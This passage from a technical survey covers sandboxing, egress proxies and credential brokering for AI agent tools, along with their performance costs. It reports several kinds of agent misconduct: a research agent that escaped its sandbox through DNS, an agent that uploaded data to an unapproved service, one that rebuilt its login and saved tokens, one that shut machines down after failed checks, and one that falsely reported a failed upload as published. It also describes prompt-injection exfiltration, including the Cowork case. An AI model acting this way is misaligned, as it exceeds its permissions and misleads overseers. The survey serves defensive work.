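1. The launcher opens the program, the linker, the library directories and the directories that the program may use.
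2. It records these descriptors where the linker and a small extra library, libpreopen, can find them.
3. It enters capability mode.
4. It starts the linker, which loads the unmodified program together with libpreopen.

If the program now tries to open `/home/dev/webshop/cart.js`, libpreopen finds the open `webshop` directory and calls the kernel to open `cart.js` beneath it. As in Ostia, the library only provides compatibility, so a program that bypasses it gets no extra access. Programs written in Go usually bypass it because they make system calls without the C library. According to kandi's listing for *capsicumizer*, another launcher that uses libpreopen, such programs can't open even the files they are allowed to use.

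The 2017 launcher handled only simple programs whose needs the user could list in advance. *CapExec* (2019) ran a single service from a file declaring its resources, but could offer only what FreeBSD's helper services supported. Leash adds a supervisor outside the sandbox. A preloaded library passes calls that the sandbox forbids to the supervisor, which checks them against a policy, asks the user when the policy requires it, and carries out approved calls itself.

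Soleimani Jadidi and Anderson used Leash to run the installer of Ruby Version Manager. This is a realistic test because the installer is a shell script that, like the patch checker, starts many other programs. It created 1,009 processes. The library intercepted 17,433 calls and passed 12,191 of them to the supervisor. The installer worked without changes, but the researchers had to alter the FreeBSD kernel so that processes in capability mode could wait for their child processes to finish.

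Other programs may fail under Leash, because any forbidden call that it doesn't yet support returns an error. The policy also has to list every path and numeric network address, with a default for the rest. The tests measured compatibility and speed but included no attacks. Stone's *Oblivious Sandboxing with Capsicum and EBPF* proposes translating the calls in the kernel with BPF programs, which should also help programs that bypass the C library.

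These wrappers confine an unmodified program, but they don't fix the confused deputy problem. Suppose a wrapper gives Hardy's compiler the whole SYSX directory so that it can write statistics. A user can again name the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the wrapper will open it because it is in that directory. Giving the compiler only the statistics file protects the billing file, but the user can still send debugging output to the statistics file. The compiler still refers to both the statistics file and the debugging file by name, so the wrapper can't determine which purpose a request serves unless the compiler is changed.

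For most agent tools, Capsicum is also on the wrong operating system. Soleimani Jadidi and Anderson find no direct equivalent on Linux.

### WebAssembly's system interface

WebAssembly is a portable instruction format that runs on many operating systems. Developers compile programs to it from languages such as C and Rust. A WebAssembly program can't make system calls. It can only call functions that its host, the runtime that executes it, has supplied.

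The WebAssembly System Interface, or WASI, standardizes these functions. According to the WASI Subgroup's *Introduction*, a program starts with no ambient authority and can do only what the host explicitly grants. To run a WebAssembly version of the patch checker, the host would open the `webshop` directory and pass the checker a reference to it. The checker could open files beneath that directory but would have no reference through which to reach the private key. The user chooses the directories at launch and doesn't have to change permissions on disk.

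Network connections fit this scheme less well. According to an older document for Wasmtime, a widely used runtime, sockets have no natural hierarchy, so there is no equivalent of handing over a directory. WASI 0.2 represented network access as a separate object. Version 0.3, released on 11 June 2026, removed that object and grants network access through the program's "world", the set of interfaces the program may use (WASI Subgroup's *WASI 0.3*). A world can include or omit sockets but doesn't specify the package host, so the runtime must also check each address to allow only that host.

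Recompiling is not always enough. The interfaces in WASI 0.3 cover files, sockets, web requests, clocks, random numbers and the command line, but none lets a program start another one. The patch checker starts a compiler and a test runner, so its developer would have to redesign it and would also need WebAssembly versions of the compiler and the tests.

### Whether existing MCP servers run unchanged

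Microsoft's agent runtime, Wassette, loads WebAssembly components and presents them to the agent as MCP tools. In an example from *Introducing Wassette* (2025), a tool that fetches web pages starts without network access. Before the agent can use the tool to summarize an article on `opensource.microsoft.com`, the user has to grant that one tool access to that one host. A grant can also cover a directory, an environment variable or an amount of memory.

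Developers write each Wassette tool as a function instead of a server, so existing MCP server code "would need to be rewritten" (Microsoft's *What is Wassette?*). Microsoft calls porting the biggest barrier to adoption. As of June 2026, the latest release was version 0.4.0, from February (GitPedia's *Wassette*), and the project's description says it isn't ready for production (MCP Directory's *microsoft/wassette*).

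Wassette's permission requests also come through the agent. If an agent gets stuck, Microsoft advises users to tell it to "please fix the permission errors". A misled agent could request a harmful permission in the same way, and the user's confirmation would be the main safeguard.

Wasmcp, a development kit for the WebAssembly platform Spin, likewise helps developers build new MCP servers as components (McDonald 2025, *Build MCP Servers with Wasmcp and Spin*).

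The company Wasmer leaves the server as it is and sandboxes the language runtime underneath. This suits MCP because most MCP servers are JavaScript or Python programs, which need a runtime anyway. Wasmer's Edge.js is a replacement for Node.js, the usual JavaScript runtime outside browsers. Akbary (2026), who runs Wasmer, says that existing programs, including MCP servers, run in it unmodified. Edge.js passes 3,592 of 3,626 selected Node.js compatibility tests, but Akbary doesn't say whether those tests used the sandboxed mode, which users have to switch on.

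In that mode, Edge.js confines system calls and native modules (the parts of a program compiled to machine code) by routing them through WASIX, which heise online's *JavaScript runtime developed with AI* describes as a superset of WASI. The JavaScript engine runs outside the WebAssembly sandbox for speed. Engines have their own protections, but a flaw in the engine could let a hostile server escape, so it is part of the trusted computing base.

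Python servers depend heavily on native modules, and Akbary's *Python on the Edge* describes supporting these modules as the main difficulty. It lists MCP servers among the programs that now run on Wasmer. The official Python project has moved more slowly. It skipped WASI 0.2 for lack of time and plans to go straight to 0.3 (*PEP 816*).

In September 2026, Wasmer released a kit that lets an agent program create local sandboxes for Python, Node.js and PHP. Akbary warns in *Wasmer SDK* that programs may fail if they need direct access to hardware, BPF or system calls that WASIX lacks. According to Wasmer's documentation, network access is off by default, and switching it on gives the sandbox access to the host's network. The patch checker would therefore either be unable to reach the package host or have access to far more of the network than it needs, unless the user added a proxy or firewall.

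Many ordinary JavaScript and Python servers will probably run unchanged on Wasmer's software. We can't estimate how many from the Node.js tests, because those check the runtime's functions individually rather than running a sample of real servers. Servers that start native programs are the hardest to run, because those programs also need WebAssembly versions.

### Sandboxes inside the tool

Adam and colleagues, at Brown University, accept changes to the tool in return for limits that can differ from one call to the next. Their concern is a server that handles several requests at once, for instance for an open-source project and a confidential one. A single sandbox around the server has to allow whatever either project needs. Their design works as follows:

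1. The developer wraps each operation that affects the outside world, such as writing a file, in a small sandbox. The sandbox takes its limits from an extra argument in the tool call.
2. A static analyser, which examines code without running it, lists the effects that each tool can have. It also checks that the developer has wrapped them and that no code changes the limits on the way to the sandbox.
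3. The server sends the resulting summary, called a synopsis, to the agent program when it connects.
4. Before each call, a policy engine on the user's side compares the synopsis with the policy for the current task. It either refuses the call or sends limits along with it, such as "write only in the workspace".

Neither the analyser nor the small sandboxes work well alone. The analyser can establish that a tool writes files but not which ones, because the path is supplied only when the tool is called. On its own, it would therefore have to reject many harmless tools. The small sandboxes can check the path, but only where the developer remembered to use them. Some tools need no sandbox. For example, one tool in the test server only drafts a plan, and the analyser can confirm that it has no outside effects.

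Each request carries its limits, much as it would carry a capability, so the server can apply a different authority for each caller, which Hardy's compiler could not do. Capsicum relies on the kernel to enforce limits, but here a library inside the tool enforces them, so the user has to trust the library and the analyser.

Adam and colleagues built a prototype for tools written in Rust and tried it on an existing MCP server for software development. They recorded sessions with two small Claude models and replayed them under four kinds of protection. There were three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version:

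- The agent saves a service key in the project and edits the shell's startup file. In the harmful version, it puts the key in the wrong directory.
- The agent edits confidential code. In the harmful version, the researchers had added hidden usage reporting to the server.
- The agent publishes a project. In the harmful version, a configuration file contains a secret key.

| Protection | Harmless versions allowed (of 3) | Harmful versions stopped (of 3) |
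|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| One sandbox around the server | 2 | 1 |
| Static analysis alone | 2 | 3 |
| Analysis and small sandboxes | 3 | 3 |

The server ran in Anthropic's sandbox under one fixed policy. The policy blocked all changes to the startup file, including the one the user wanted, and left the network open, so it stopped neither leak. Blocking network access would have stopped both leaks, but it would also have stopped the legitimate publishing.

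The test is a demonstration with only three scenarios, too few to estimate a success rate. It also heavily favored the combined design, because the researchers assumed a source of correct policies for every prompt and told the agent whether the configuration file held a secret. Much of the improvement may come from those policies rather than the position of the sandboxes. A launcher could apply similar policies to an unmodified local server by restarting it under new limits for each call, but the server would lose anything it kept in memory between calls, and requests with different limits would need separate processes.

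Rust's strict rules make the analysis easier, and Adam and colleagues expect it would reject more valid calls in Python and JavaScript. The analyser also can't analyse what a tool does through a shell command, a database or a web service. For shell commands, the prototype relies on controls outside the program: a temporary layer for file changes and a proxy that allows only chosen domains. The patch checker does most of its work through the compiler and test runner it starts, so a developer who adopted this design would still depend largely on an outer sandbox.

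## Harm done through access the policy allows

Even a flawless outer sandbox has to let the patch checker read its project files and connect to the package host. The checker can therefore send the contents of the project's password file to that host without violating the policy. For the same reason, AgentBound did not stop the redirected payment or the database attack, both of which used only permissions the user had granted.

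### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives data to a service, which is someone else's untrusted program. Designers already knew how to keep such a program away from the customer's other data. The service could still do its job badly, which would be evident from its output, or send its owner the data it was given, generally without leaving any sign. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. Anthropic similarly observes that after a misled agent has sent data out, the log contains only a successful, authorized call.

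Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel:

- Storage is anything that the service can write and an unconfined program can read, such as a file.
- Legitimate channels carry output that the service has to produce. Lampson's example is the bill, which goes to the service's owner and could encode a few bits of the customer's data.
- Covert channels are not meant to carry information at all. A service can vary how heavily it loads the machine, for instance, and another program can measure the effect.

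For the patch checker, the project folder is storage, the report and the package requests are legitimate channels, and the timing of those requests is a covert channel. Lampson also requires a confined program to keep no information between calls. A tool server that keeps running fails this requirement because it can collect data from a confidential project and release it during a later call for a public project.

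The simplest solution would be to forbid the program to call any other program, but Lampson found this quite impractical, since even harmless-looking system calls can leak data. A weaker rule lets a confined program call another one if that program is also confined, or if the customer trusts it not to leak the data or help anyone else do so. The package host meets neither condition. For the remaining channels, Lampson proposed "masking", in which the customer determines everything the program puts into them. The customer would work out the bill from the vendor's published prices. For covert channels, the operating system would have to enforce what the customer specified, for example by slowing the program down. A less demanding option is to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

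Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that closing storage and legitimate channels reduces performance only a little, while closing covert channels reduces it unreasonably, according to a lecture from Purdue University. Agent sandboxes mostly leave covert channels open. It makes sense to close the other channels first, because an ordinary web request can carry a whole file and a covert channel may carry very little. But legitimate channels are harder to close for an agent's tool than for Lampson's service, because the customer can calculate the service's bill but usually can't predict the content of a web request.

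A channel can also stay open because nobody thought of it. Ghosh cites a September 2026 OpenAI report in which a research agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot through the domain name system, which translates host names into addresses. The sandbox's network filter did not cover that system. To close this channel, Tracekit Box doesn't look up unapproved names, even on the host, because a lookup would send the name, and anything encoded in it, to that domain's servers.

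### What an egress proxy can decide

An egress proxy is an intermediary that all outgoing traffic must pass through and that can block it. It works only if the tool has no other route to the network. On Linux, Claude Code runs sandboxed commands in a network namespace without an outside connection, and on macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks connections to anything but the proxy. Programs find the proxy through environment variables, and a program that ignores them can't connect.

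This is secure but breaks some legitimate programs. According to Anthropic's documentation for the sandbox, most database drivers, plain `ssh` and anything that uses UDP can't connect, even to an allowed host. Anthropic suggests running the affected command outside the sandbox, where it has neither file nor network limits.

A proxy's rules can only be as precise as the information it receives:

| What the proxy can read | A rule it can apply | What it still can't distinguish |
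|---|---|---|
| The address | Refuse private networks and services on the user's machine | Two websites that share an address |
| The host name | Allow the package host and refuse unknown hosts | A download and an upload, or two customers' accounts |
| The decrypted request | Allow certain paths, operations or credentials | Private and public content, unless a rule describes the content |

Checking IP addresses helps protect internal services, although addresses are a poor basis for allowing websites. The proxy in Docker's *Network policies* first checks the host name. If no rule explicitly allows that host, it also checks the address against blocked ranges, which catches an unfamiliar name that resolves to the user's own machine. Claude Code's proxy refuses even an allowed name if it resolves only to local addresses. A proxy must also connect to the same address that it checked. Tracekit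 Box looks up a name once and uses that result for both the check and the connection, so a later change in the lookup result can't send the connection to an unchecked address.

Host names are better for ordinary allowlists, and they prevent a common kind of accident. Microsoft describes one involving Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in cloud services. The agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for images, so it uploaded the screenshot to a free text-recognition service it found on the internet. It was a test image, but the agent could have sent a customer's data the same way. Microsoft's new design blocks unapproved destinations, so the upload would fail.

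By default, Claude Code's proxy relies on the host name that the program supplies and doesn't decrypt the connection. Anthropic warns that a request might therefore reach a host other than the one named. Tracekit Box reduces this risk by requiring the name in the encrypted connection's opening message to match the requested host and refusing connections that hide the name.

### What decryption requires

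HTTPS is meant to prevent an intermediary from reading a request. The tool expects the host to present a certificate signed by an authority that the tool trusts. An inspecting proxy presents its own certificate for that host, which the tool accepts only if it trusts the proxy's certificate authority. The proxy then decrypts the request, checks it and forwards it to the host over a second encrypted connection.

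Decrypting a tool's traffic often requires no change to the tool's code. The small open-source sandbox deer, for example, sets environment variables that tell Node.js, git and other programs where to find the certificate of its certificate authority. Decryption lets deer apply rules to parts of a website. On GitHub's API it allows only the paths for repositories and queries, and on `github.com` itself only the paths that git uses.

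Some programs accept only a certificate that their developer chose in advance, a practice called certificate pinning. Sandbox0's *Network Policy* lists these programs as unsupported, along with language runtimes that don't trust the added certificate authority. Docker offers a bypass that passes a named host's encrypted traffic straight through. The tool then works, but the proxy can no longer inspect its requests to that host or add credentials to them.

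An inspecting proxy also becomes part of the trusted computing base. It can read passwords in the traffic it decrypts, and anyone who steals its certificate authority's private key may be able to impersonate websites to the tool. Tracekit Box limits the damage by creating a separate certificate authority for each microVM, valid only for the hosts that receive credentials from the proxy.

Buyers should also ask what a proxy does with the requests it decrypts. Claude Code's experimental decryption setting lets the proxy insert credentials but adds no content filter. Docker's proxy decrypts HTTPS by default, but according to its documentation, network filtering does not inspect the content.

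### The Cowork file uploads

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, the security firm PromptArmor documented a way to steal users' files (The Decoder, *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*). Cowork's allowlist included `api.anthropic.com` because the product can't work without Anthropic's service. According to Anthropic's later account, the attack began with a malicious file in the user's workspace that contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and uploaded them with that key.

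The proxy let the upload through because the host name was on its list. The virtual machine worked as intended, but Anthropic's service stored the files in the account that owned the key, which was the attacker's. In Lampson's terms, a confined program had called an outside service that was neither confined nor trusted to keep the data from others.

Checking the host name could not reveal the problem, because the user's account and the attacker's were at the same host. The requests could be told apart only by the credential, which was encrypted. Anthropic therefore added a proxy that decrypts traffic to its API and passes only requests with the session token issued to that virtual machine. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere.

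The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine. Anthropic's servers couldn't make the same check, because they can't distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other customer's program. However, a program that took over the virtual machine's kernel could presumably interfere with a proxy running there.

Anthropic now regards each allowlist entry as granting every function that a program can reach at that domain, whereas it had earlier thought of the list as a filter on destinations. Before approving a host, a user should therefore consider what data a stranger with an account there could receive. Both Anthropic and Docker warn that a broad entry such as `github.com` can let data out. Ghosh gives a less obvious example, in which a download service for the Go programming language can relay data to another host because it fetches files for its caller.

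Anthropic's fix works because every legitimate request from Cowork carries a token that the proxy recognizes. A public package host may allow downloads without an account, so there would be no token to check. The proxy could limit the patch checker to downloads, but the checker could still send out a little data in the package names it requests.

### A guard, a sandbox and a mediator

In November 2026, *Where Agent Defenses Fail* measured what happens when a sandbox has no network and another component sends approved requests for it. An agent worked on small programming tasks, some of which required it to upload a status report to an approved service. In the attack versions, a document, script or tool result told the agent to do something harmful, such as sending a secret to that same service. The researchers combined three controls:

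- A guard checked each call that the agent proposed. Its network rule covered the destination but not the content.
- A sandbox ran the tools in a container without network access and made protected files read-only.
- A mediator outside the sandbox sent the requests that the guard had approved.

The two experiments planted a new fake secret in each run, recorded what arrived at two local servers, and compared the files before and after, so the results don't depend on the controls' own logs. The first experiment had seven attack tasks and four harmless ones, and the second had 18 attack tasks and 12 harmless ones. Each task ran twice in each of five configurations, which made 110 runs in the first experiment and 300 in the second.

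| Configuration | Attacks with harm, first test (of 14) | Harmless runs completed, first test (of 8) | Attacks with harm, second test (of 36) | Harmless runs completed, second test (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added control | 7 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| Guard | 2 | 8 | 6 | 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 | 8 | 4 | 24 |
| The same, with a search for secret text | 0 | 8 | 2 | 24 |

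The sandbox alone prevented all harm but also blocked every legitimate upload. In the second test, all 12 harmless runs that needed the network failed, while the other 12 succeeded. The mediator restored the uploads but also allowed as many disclosures as the guard had on its own, two in the first test and four in the second. In this combination, the sandbox still prevented two changes to protected files that the guard had missed.

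In the last configuration, the mediator refused any upload that contained a complete line from a registered secret file. This check blocked every disclosure in the first test but missed two in the second, because it detected the secret in only one form.

The study used one agent, one locally run model and hand-written attacks that did not adapt to the defences. Both failures of the text search came from repeats of a single task. The sandbox's result of zero failures in 36 is still statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 8% on tasks like these. The results can't be used to estimate how often real agents leak data, but one counterexample is enough to show that approving a destination doesn't make every request sent there safe.

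A follow-up of 80 runs replaced the researchers' controls with two existing products, the guard SafeAgents and the sandbox OpenShell. SafeAgents included a content scanner and a model that judged suspicious calls. With OpenShell alone, none of 12 attacks did harm, but the agent completed only two of four harmless runs. With both products and the researchers' mediator, the agent completed all four harmless runs, but two of seven valid attack runs disclosed the secret. The SafeAgents judge did not examine either of the requests that disclosed it.

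The other five attack runs in that configuration didn't count because the judge didn't return a usable verdict, probably because it ran out of space for its answer. SafeAgents blocks a call when this happens, which is safe but doesn't show how accurate the judge is.

### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

Kodathala's gateway and Tracekit Box keep the real keys outside the sandbox and add them to approved requests, an arrangement known as credential brokering.

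Microsoft adopted brokering after an early test in which Azure SRE Agent's GitHub access token expired. The agent studied its own source code, rebuilt the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens to disk. An allowlist would not have protected those tokens, because a thief could have used them at GitHub, which the agent had to reach.

Microsoft left git and the command-line tools for its cloud unchanged. The tools request credentials as usual but receive a placeholder that is valid for one tool call, one destination, one operation and one use. A placeholder that lets the agent push code to one repository doesn't work for another.

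Brokering causes trouble when a program has to use the secret itself. Sandbox0 can't support older programs that must read a fixed key from a file or an environment variable. Requests to Amazon's cloud carry a signature calculated from the secret key, so Claude Code's proxy has to sign them again. It can't re-sign streaming uploads or links signed in advance, so those requests fail. On macOS, Claude Code can't give a program a placeholder copy of a credential file, so it blocks the file, and tools that need the file to log in don't work in the sandbox.

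Brokering also protects a key from theft better than from misuse. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a service that keeps a developer's SSH keys on the host but lets any process in the sandbox use it to authenticate or sign data. A hostile patch checker could therefore use a key without being able to copy it, for as long as the sandbox runs and wherever the network rules allow.

Credential brokering alone would not have prevented the Cowork uploads either. The user's credentials were already outside the virtual machine, but the attacker supplied another key. A proxy that supplies the right credentials must also refuse unknown ones.

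Some secrets appear in the ordinary data an agent reads. Azure SRE Agent once found a credential in a customer's code repository, repeated it in its report, and stored it in memory with a reminder not to use it. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool output before the model receives it, but the filter can't remove secrets it doesn't recognize.

### Giving the tool a narrower account

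A service account belongs to a program rather than a person, and the remote service enforces the account's limits. Anthropic notes that a company can use an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change live data. A database account with narrow permissions would also have limited the commands in the attack that AgentBound couldn't block.

Read-only access prevents legitimate updates, and it doesn't prevent leaks, because a leak only requires reading. To limit leaks, the account must also have no access to tables or records the task doesn't need. Somebody has to identify those and maintain an account for each kind of task.

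Limiting an agent's permissions can't prevent a harmful action that needs the same permission as a useful one. Microsoft instructed Azure SRE Agent to shut down certain virtual machines after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent remembered a similar case in which the shutdown had been safe, and went ahead with the shutdown. Removing its permission to shut down machines would have prevented the mistake, but it would also have prevented the agent from doing its job.

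For now, Microsoft lets the agent read without approval, requires a person to approve every change, and blocks deletions. The agent can't restart a failed service at night unless somebody is awake to approve it. Microsoft is developing a separate guard that checks the operation, its target and how current the evidence is, which it calls the least settled part of the design.

### Fixing the content in advance

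Lampson's masking suggests a stricter remedy, in which the user decides beforehand exactly what a request may contain. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* tested such a content contract in a separate experiment of 12 runs. The mediator accepted only four exact versions of a public status message, sent to one address.

The contract blocked both attacks but also both harmless uploads. In the harmless runs, the agent wrote a backslash and the letter "n" where the contract required an actual line break. After each of the four refusals, the agent told the user it had published the report. A second version of the contract accepted several ways of writing a line break, and in four more runs it allowed both harmless uploads and blocked both attacks. The researchers wrote that version after seeing the first one fail, and it still allows only one fixed message.

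A contract suits requests with predictable content, such as a status report or a payment to a known recipient. It would block a bug report or a summary in the agent's own words. For the patch checker, before applying the patch, the developer could list the exact libraries and versions the project needs. The proxy would then refuse any other package request, including a legitimate one for a new library the patch introduces.

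### Following the data

Labels, as used in ActPlane and Tether, let a program read secret content but then restrict where that content may go. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* tested a crude version of this in another experiment. Once the agent asked to read a registered secret file, a rule blocked all its later web requests and shell commands. No attack did harm with the rule in place. But in the harmless version of the same task, the rule blocked all five web requests and all five shell commands the agent attempted after the read, and both runs reached their step limit.

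Finer labels block less. The same study cites CaMeL, an agent design that labels individual values and separates the plan from untrusted data so that the data can't redirect the plan. CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without a defence. CaMeL can label what goes into an unmodified tool such as the patch checker, but it can't follow individual values inside the tool, so the safe choice is to treat the checker's whole report as if it contained everything the checker has read.

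For the patch checker, it may be easier to separate the project's passwords from the network connection by splitting the work into stages, as Sandlock allows. The first stage could download the libraries without access to the passwords, and the second could run the tests with the passwords but no network. Any test that needs an outside service would then fail.

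## What enforcement costs in time and computing

Splitting the patch checker's work into two stages means starting two sandboxes instead of one, and each start takes time. A control can also slow down every operation it intercepts, and it can make the tool wait while a language model or a person decides. Together these delays give a simple formula:

added time = startups × startup cost + operations × cost per operation + decisions × decision time

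Each overhead is relative to running the same tool without the control. The formula treats the delays as sequential, so it overestimates the total if, for example, an agent starts several tool servers in parallel. It also leaves out the work an agent repeats after a refusal.

Bühler and colleagues published enough figures for AgentBound in July 2026 to calculate the first two terms. On a Debian virtual machine with 16 processor cores and 32 GB of memory, the container raised the Google Maps server's startup time from 76 to 394.6 milliseconds. After startup, operations such as reading a file took an average of 0.29 milliseconds longer in the container. A session with one start and 10,000 such operations would therefore take 0.32 + 2.9 = 3.2 seconds longer. If the agent restarted the server for each of 200 tool calls, startup alone would add about 64 seconds.

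### Starting the sandbox

Bühler and colleagues timed five servers on the Debian machine and on a MacBook Pro with an M3 Pro processor and 36 GB of memory. The table gives the mean of five runs in milliseconds.

| Server | Debian, no container | Debian, AgentBound | Mac, no container | Mac, AgentBound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | 76 | 394.6 | 79.2 | 237.4 |
| SSH key demonstration | 175.8 | 608.4 | 156.6 | 359.4 |
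| Time | 495 | 675.9 | 342.2 | 502.2 |
| Weather | 620.2 | 856.6 | 553.9 | 643.3 |
| WeChat | 679.3 | 955.1 | 567 | 887.6 |

The container added between 181 and 433 milliseconds to server startup on Debian and between 89 and 321 on the Mac. The Google Maps server took five times as long to start on Debian, but only because it starts quickly without the container. The WeChat server's delay was nearly as long, but its startup time rose by only 41%.

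Bühler and colleagues consider the delay negligible because an agent usually starts a server once and keeps using it. That is reasonable, but their timings exclude downloading and installing the server's package, so a first start can take much longer. Restarting a server for every call can also make sense, because a fresh process keeps nothing in memory from earlier calls.

A lighter sandbox saves a lot of time when tools restart often. In May 2026, Wang and Zheng timed `/bin/echo`, a program that only prints its arguments, on a workstation with an AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds, for a total of about 6, and Docker took about 44 times as long. Over 200 commands, Sandlock would add about one second and Docker more than 50. This comparison is fairer than one between Sandlock's 5 milliseconds and AgentBound's 319, because Sandlock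 and Docker ran the same program on the same machine.

Wang and Zheng aimed for a startup time under 10 milliseconds, and Sandlock met that goal in this test. They also list rough startup times of 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap and similar launchers, 100 for Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker without administrative rights. Their own benchmarks covered only Sandlock, ordinary Docker and programs without a sandbox.

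Ghosh also puts Firecracker's boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds, but that figure comes from the 2020 Firecracker paper, not from a measurement of Tracekit Box.

A program like `/bin/echo` loads almost nothing before it runs, but code written by agents often needs libraries and datasets, and loading them slows startup (*Readie*, 2026). *Readie* presents a sandbox for such code that restores a memory snapshot with the libraries and datasets already loaded. In a November 2026 test with 15,000 scripts, this reduced both startup time and total running time. Keeping one live process for many requests would also avoid repeated loading, but *Readie* warns that sharing its memory can weaken the isolation between requests.

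### Checking each operation

The time needed to check a system call depends mostly on whether the kernel can decide by itself or has to wait for another process. *SysComb* (2026), a paper on a system-call filter, measured this time in August 2026 with `getpid`, which returns the process's ID. The kernel does so little work for this call that almost all the extra time comes from the check.

| Kind of check | Time per call | Time added by a million calls |
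|---|---|---|
| None | 166 nanoseconds | None |
| Seccomp filter | 217 nanoseconds | 0.05 seconds |
| Seccomp user notification | 5,167 nanoseconds | 5 seconds |
| Slowest separate monitor tested | 12,019 nanoseconds | 11.9 seconds |

At these rates, user notification would delay the patch checker by one second for every 200,000 calls passed to a supervisor. A real supervisor takes longer because it also has to read the arguments and consult a policy. But ordinary programs spend most of their time on work other than system calls, so *SysComb* expects a much smaller relative slowdown for them than for `getpid`.

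A seccomp filter can add too little delay to measure reliably. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) ran LMBench, a set of small operating-system tests, with and without filters. Some tests ran faster with a filter, so the variation between runs was larger than the filter's effect. The order of the rules still affects how long a filter takes, because the kernel checks them in turn until one matches.

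There are fewer timings for Landlock. *Locking Down Science Gateways with Landlock and Seccomp* (2025) gives its performance a favourable mark rather than a measurement in a comparison table. Wang and Zheng found that most of Sandlock's startup overhead came from building the Landlock rules and setting up seccomp. They report that, once set up, Landlock's port rules add no overhead to network calls because the traffic stays in the kernel.

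A rule that names a host adds more overhead because Sandlock's supervisor has to handle the traffic. On Wang and Zheng's workstation, sending a 256-byte message and receiving a reply took 20 microseconds without a sandbox and 55 with both programs under supervision. At that rate, supervision would add 0.35 seconds to ten thousand exchanges. This could matter for a busy local database, but hardly for the patch checker, which downloads a few libraries over the internet.

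Zheng and colleagues timed individual system calls under ActPlane in June 2026 on an Intel Core Ultra 9 285K processor with Linux 6.15.11. The table gives medians in microseconds. No rule blocked any operation during these tests.

| Operation | Without ActPlane | 32 rules | 100 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a program | 248.30 | 314.86 | 317.03 |
| Open a file | 0.58 | 6.92 | 13.40 |
| Write to a file | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
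| Open a connection | 0.58 | 1.98 | 3.17 |

With 100 rules, opening a file took 23 times as long. This sounds prohibitive, but 10,000 opened files would add only 0.13 seconds.

ActPlane's figures can't be compared with AgentBound's 0.29 milliseconds per operation to determine which system is faster. Each ActPlane figure covers one system call, whereas AgentBound's is an average over four larger actions: reading an environment variable, reading a file, writing a file and fetching a web page.

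The only recent figures for gVisor are rough. In March 2026, Maiti estimated that it added 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection and 20% to 40% to the time needed to read files sequentially. The figures come from the healthcare company's agents, and Maiti doesn't describe a benchmark. The connection delay is small compared with the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds that those agents waited for each model response. But the slower reads would delay a tool that reads many files, such as a compiler, much more than an agent that mostly waits for a model.

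*ClawLess* says that BPF programs run with minimal overhead, but it doesn't measure the overhead of its own combination of BPF and a user-space kernel.

### Waiting for a decision

In their November 2026 test, Joos and Pradel gave an agent 85 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with no attacks. AgentBouncer made 28,167 decisions in an average task and sent 7.8 of them to a language model, which took 3.3 seconds per decision. Average task time rose from 60 seconds without a defence to 108 seconds with AgentBouncer. Joos and Pradel do not name the hardware.

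They attribute the delay to the model's decisions, but the formula gives only 7.8 × 3.3 = 26 seconds for those decisions, about half of the 48 added. If intercepting requests caused the remaining 22 seconds, each interception would have added about 0.8 milliseconds. That is far more than the 5 microseconds that *SysComb* measured for user notification, which would add only 0.14 seconds over 28,167 calls. AgentBouncer's own processing, its network proxy and differences in what the agent did may all have contributed, but the published figures don't separate them.

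The agent took 57 seconds with Llama Guard checking its first prompt and 60 seconds with no defence. An extra check can't make the agent work faster, so differences this small between runs are not meaningful here.

AgentBouncer is practical only because it rarely consults the model. Joos and Pradel replayed their logs and calculated that, without the preset profile and the caches, the model would have to make 28,164 decisions per task, which would take 25.5 hours and cost about $13. With both in place, the decisions cost less than half a cent per task, and total model costs were 38% higher than without a defence. AgentSentinel, which made 63.7 model calls per task, increased task time by 356% and model costs by 364%.

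The formula leaves out the money an agent spends on attempts that the guard refuses. When Llama Guard checked every tool call, this spending more than doubled the agent's own model bill, from $0.0095 to $0.0202 per task, excluding the cost of the checks.

People can take much longer than a model to decide whether to allow an action. Tracekit Box gives a person up to two minutes to approve a connection, so eight requests could add 16 minutes. AgentBouncer's model made about as many decisions in 26 seconds. Using fixed rules for predictable decisions therefore saves far more time than making interception faster.

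### Comparing whole workloads

A percentage depends on how long the work takes without the control.

| System and date | Workload | Machine | Compared with no control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActPlane, June 2026 | Replay of 68 recorded tool actions | Intel Core Ultra 9 285K | 1.9% longer with 32 rules |
| ActPlane, June 2026 | Building the Linux kernel | Intel Core Ultra 9 285K | 6.5% longer with 32 rules, up to 8.4% with 100 |
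| Sandlock, May 2026 | 100,000 requests to the database Redis | AMD Ryzen 5 5500U | No measurable difference |
| Docker, May 2026 | The same Redis test | AMD Ryzen 5 5500U | About 24% fewer requests per second |
| AgentBouncer, November 2026 | 85 programming tasks | Not stated | 79% longer |

ActPlane's tests involved no decisions by a model, and no rule fired, so we can't conclude that it is about 40 times as efficient as AgentBouncer. Zheng and colleagues also attribute the low figure for recorded tool actions to pauses for the agent's model, when ActPlane has little to do. The kernel build has no such pauses, so it is a better test of the enforcement itself.

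AgentBouncer's 79% increase in task time is high partly because the tasks were short. Adding the same 48 seconds to a 20-minute task would increase its time by 4%, though a longer task would probably need more decisions and therefore have a longer delay.

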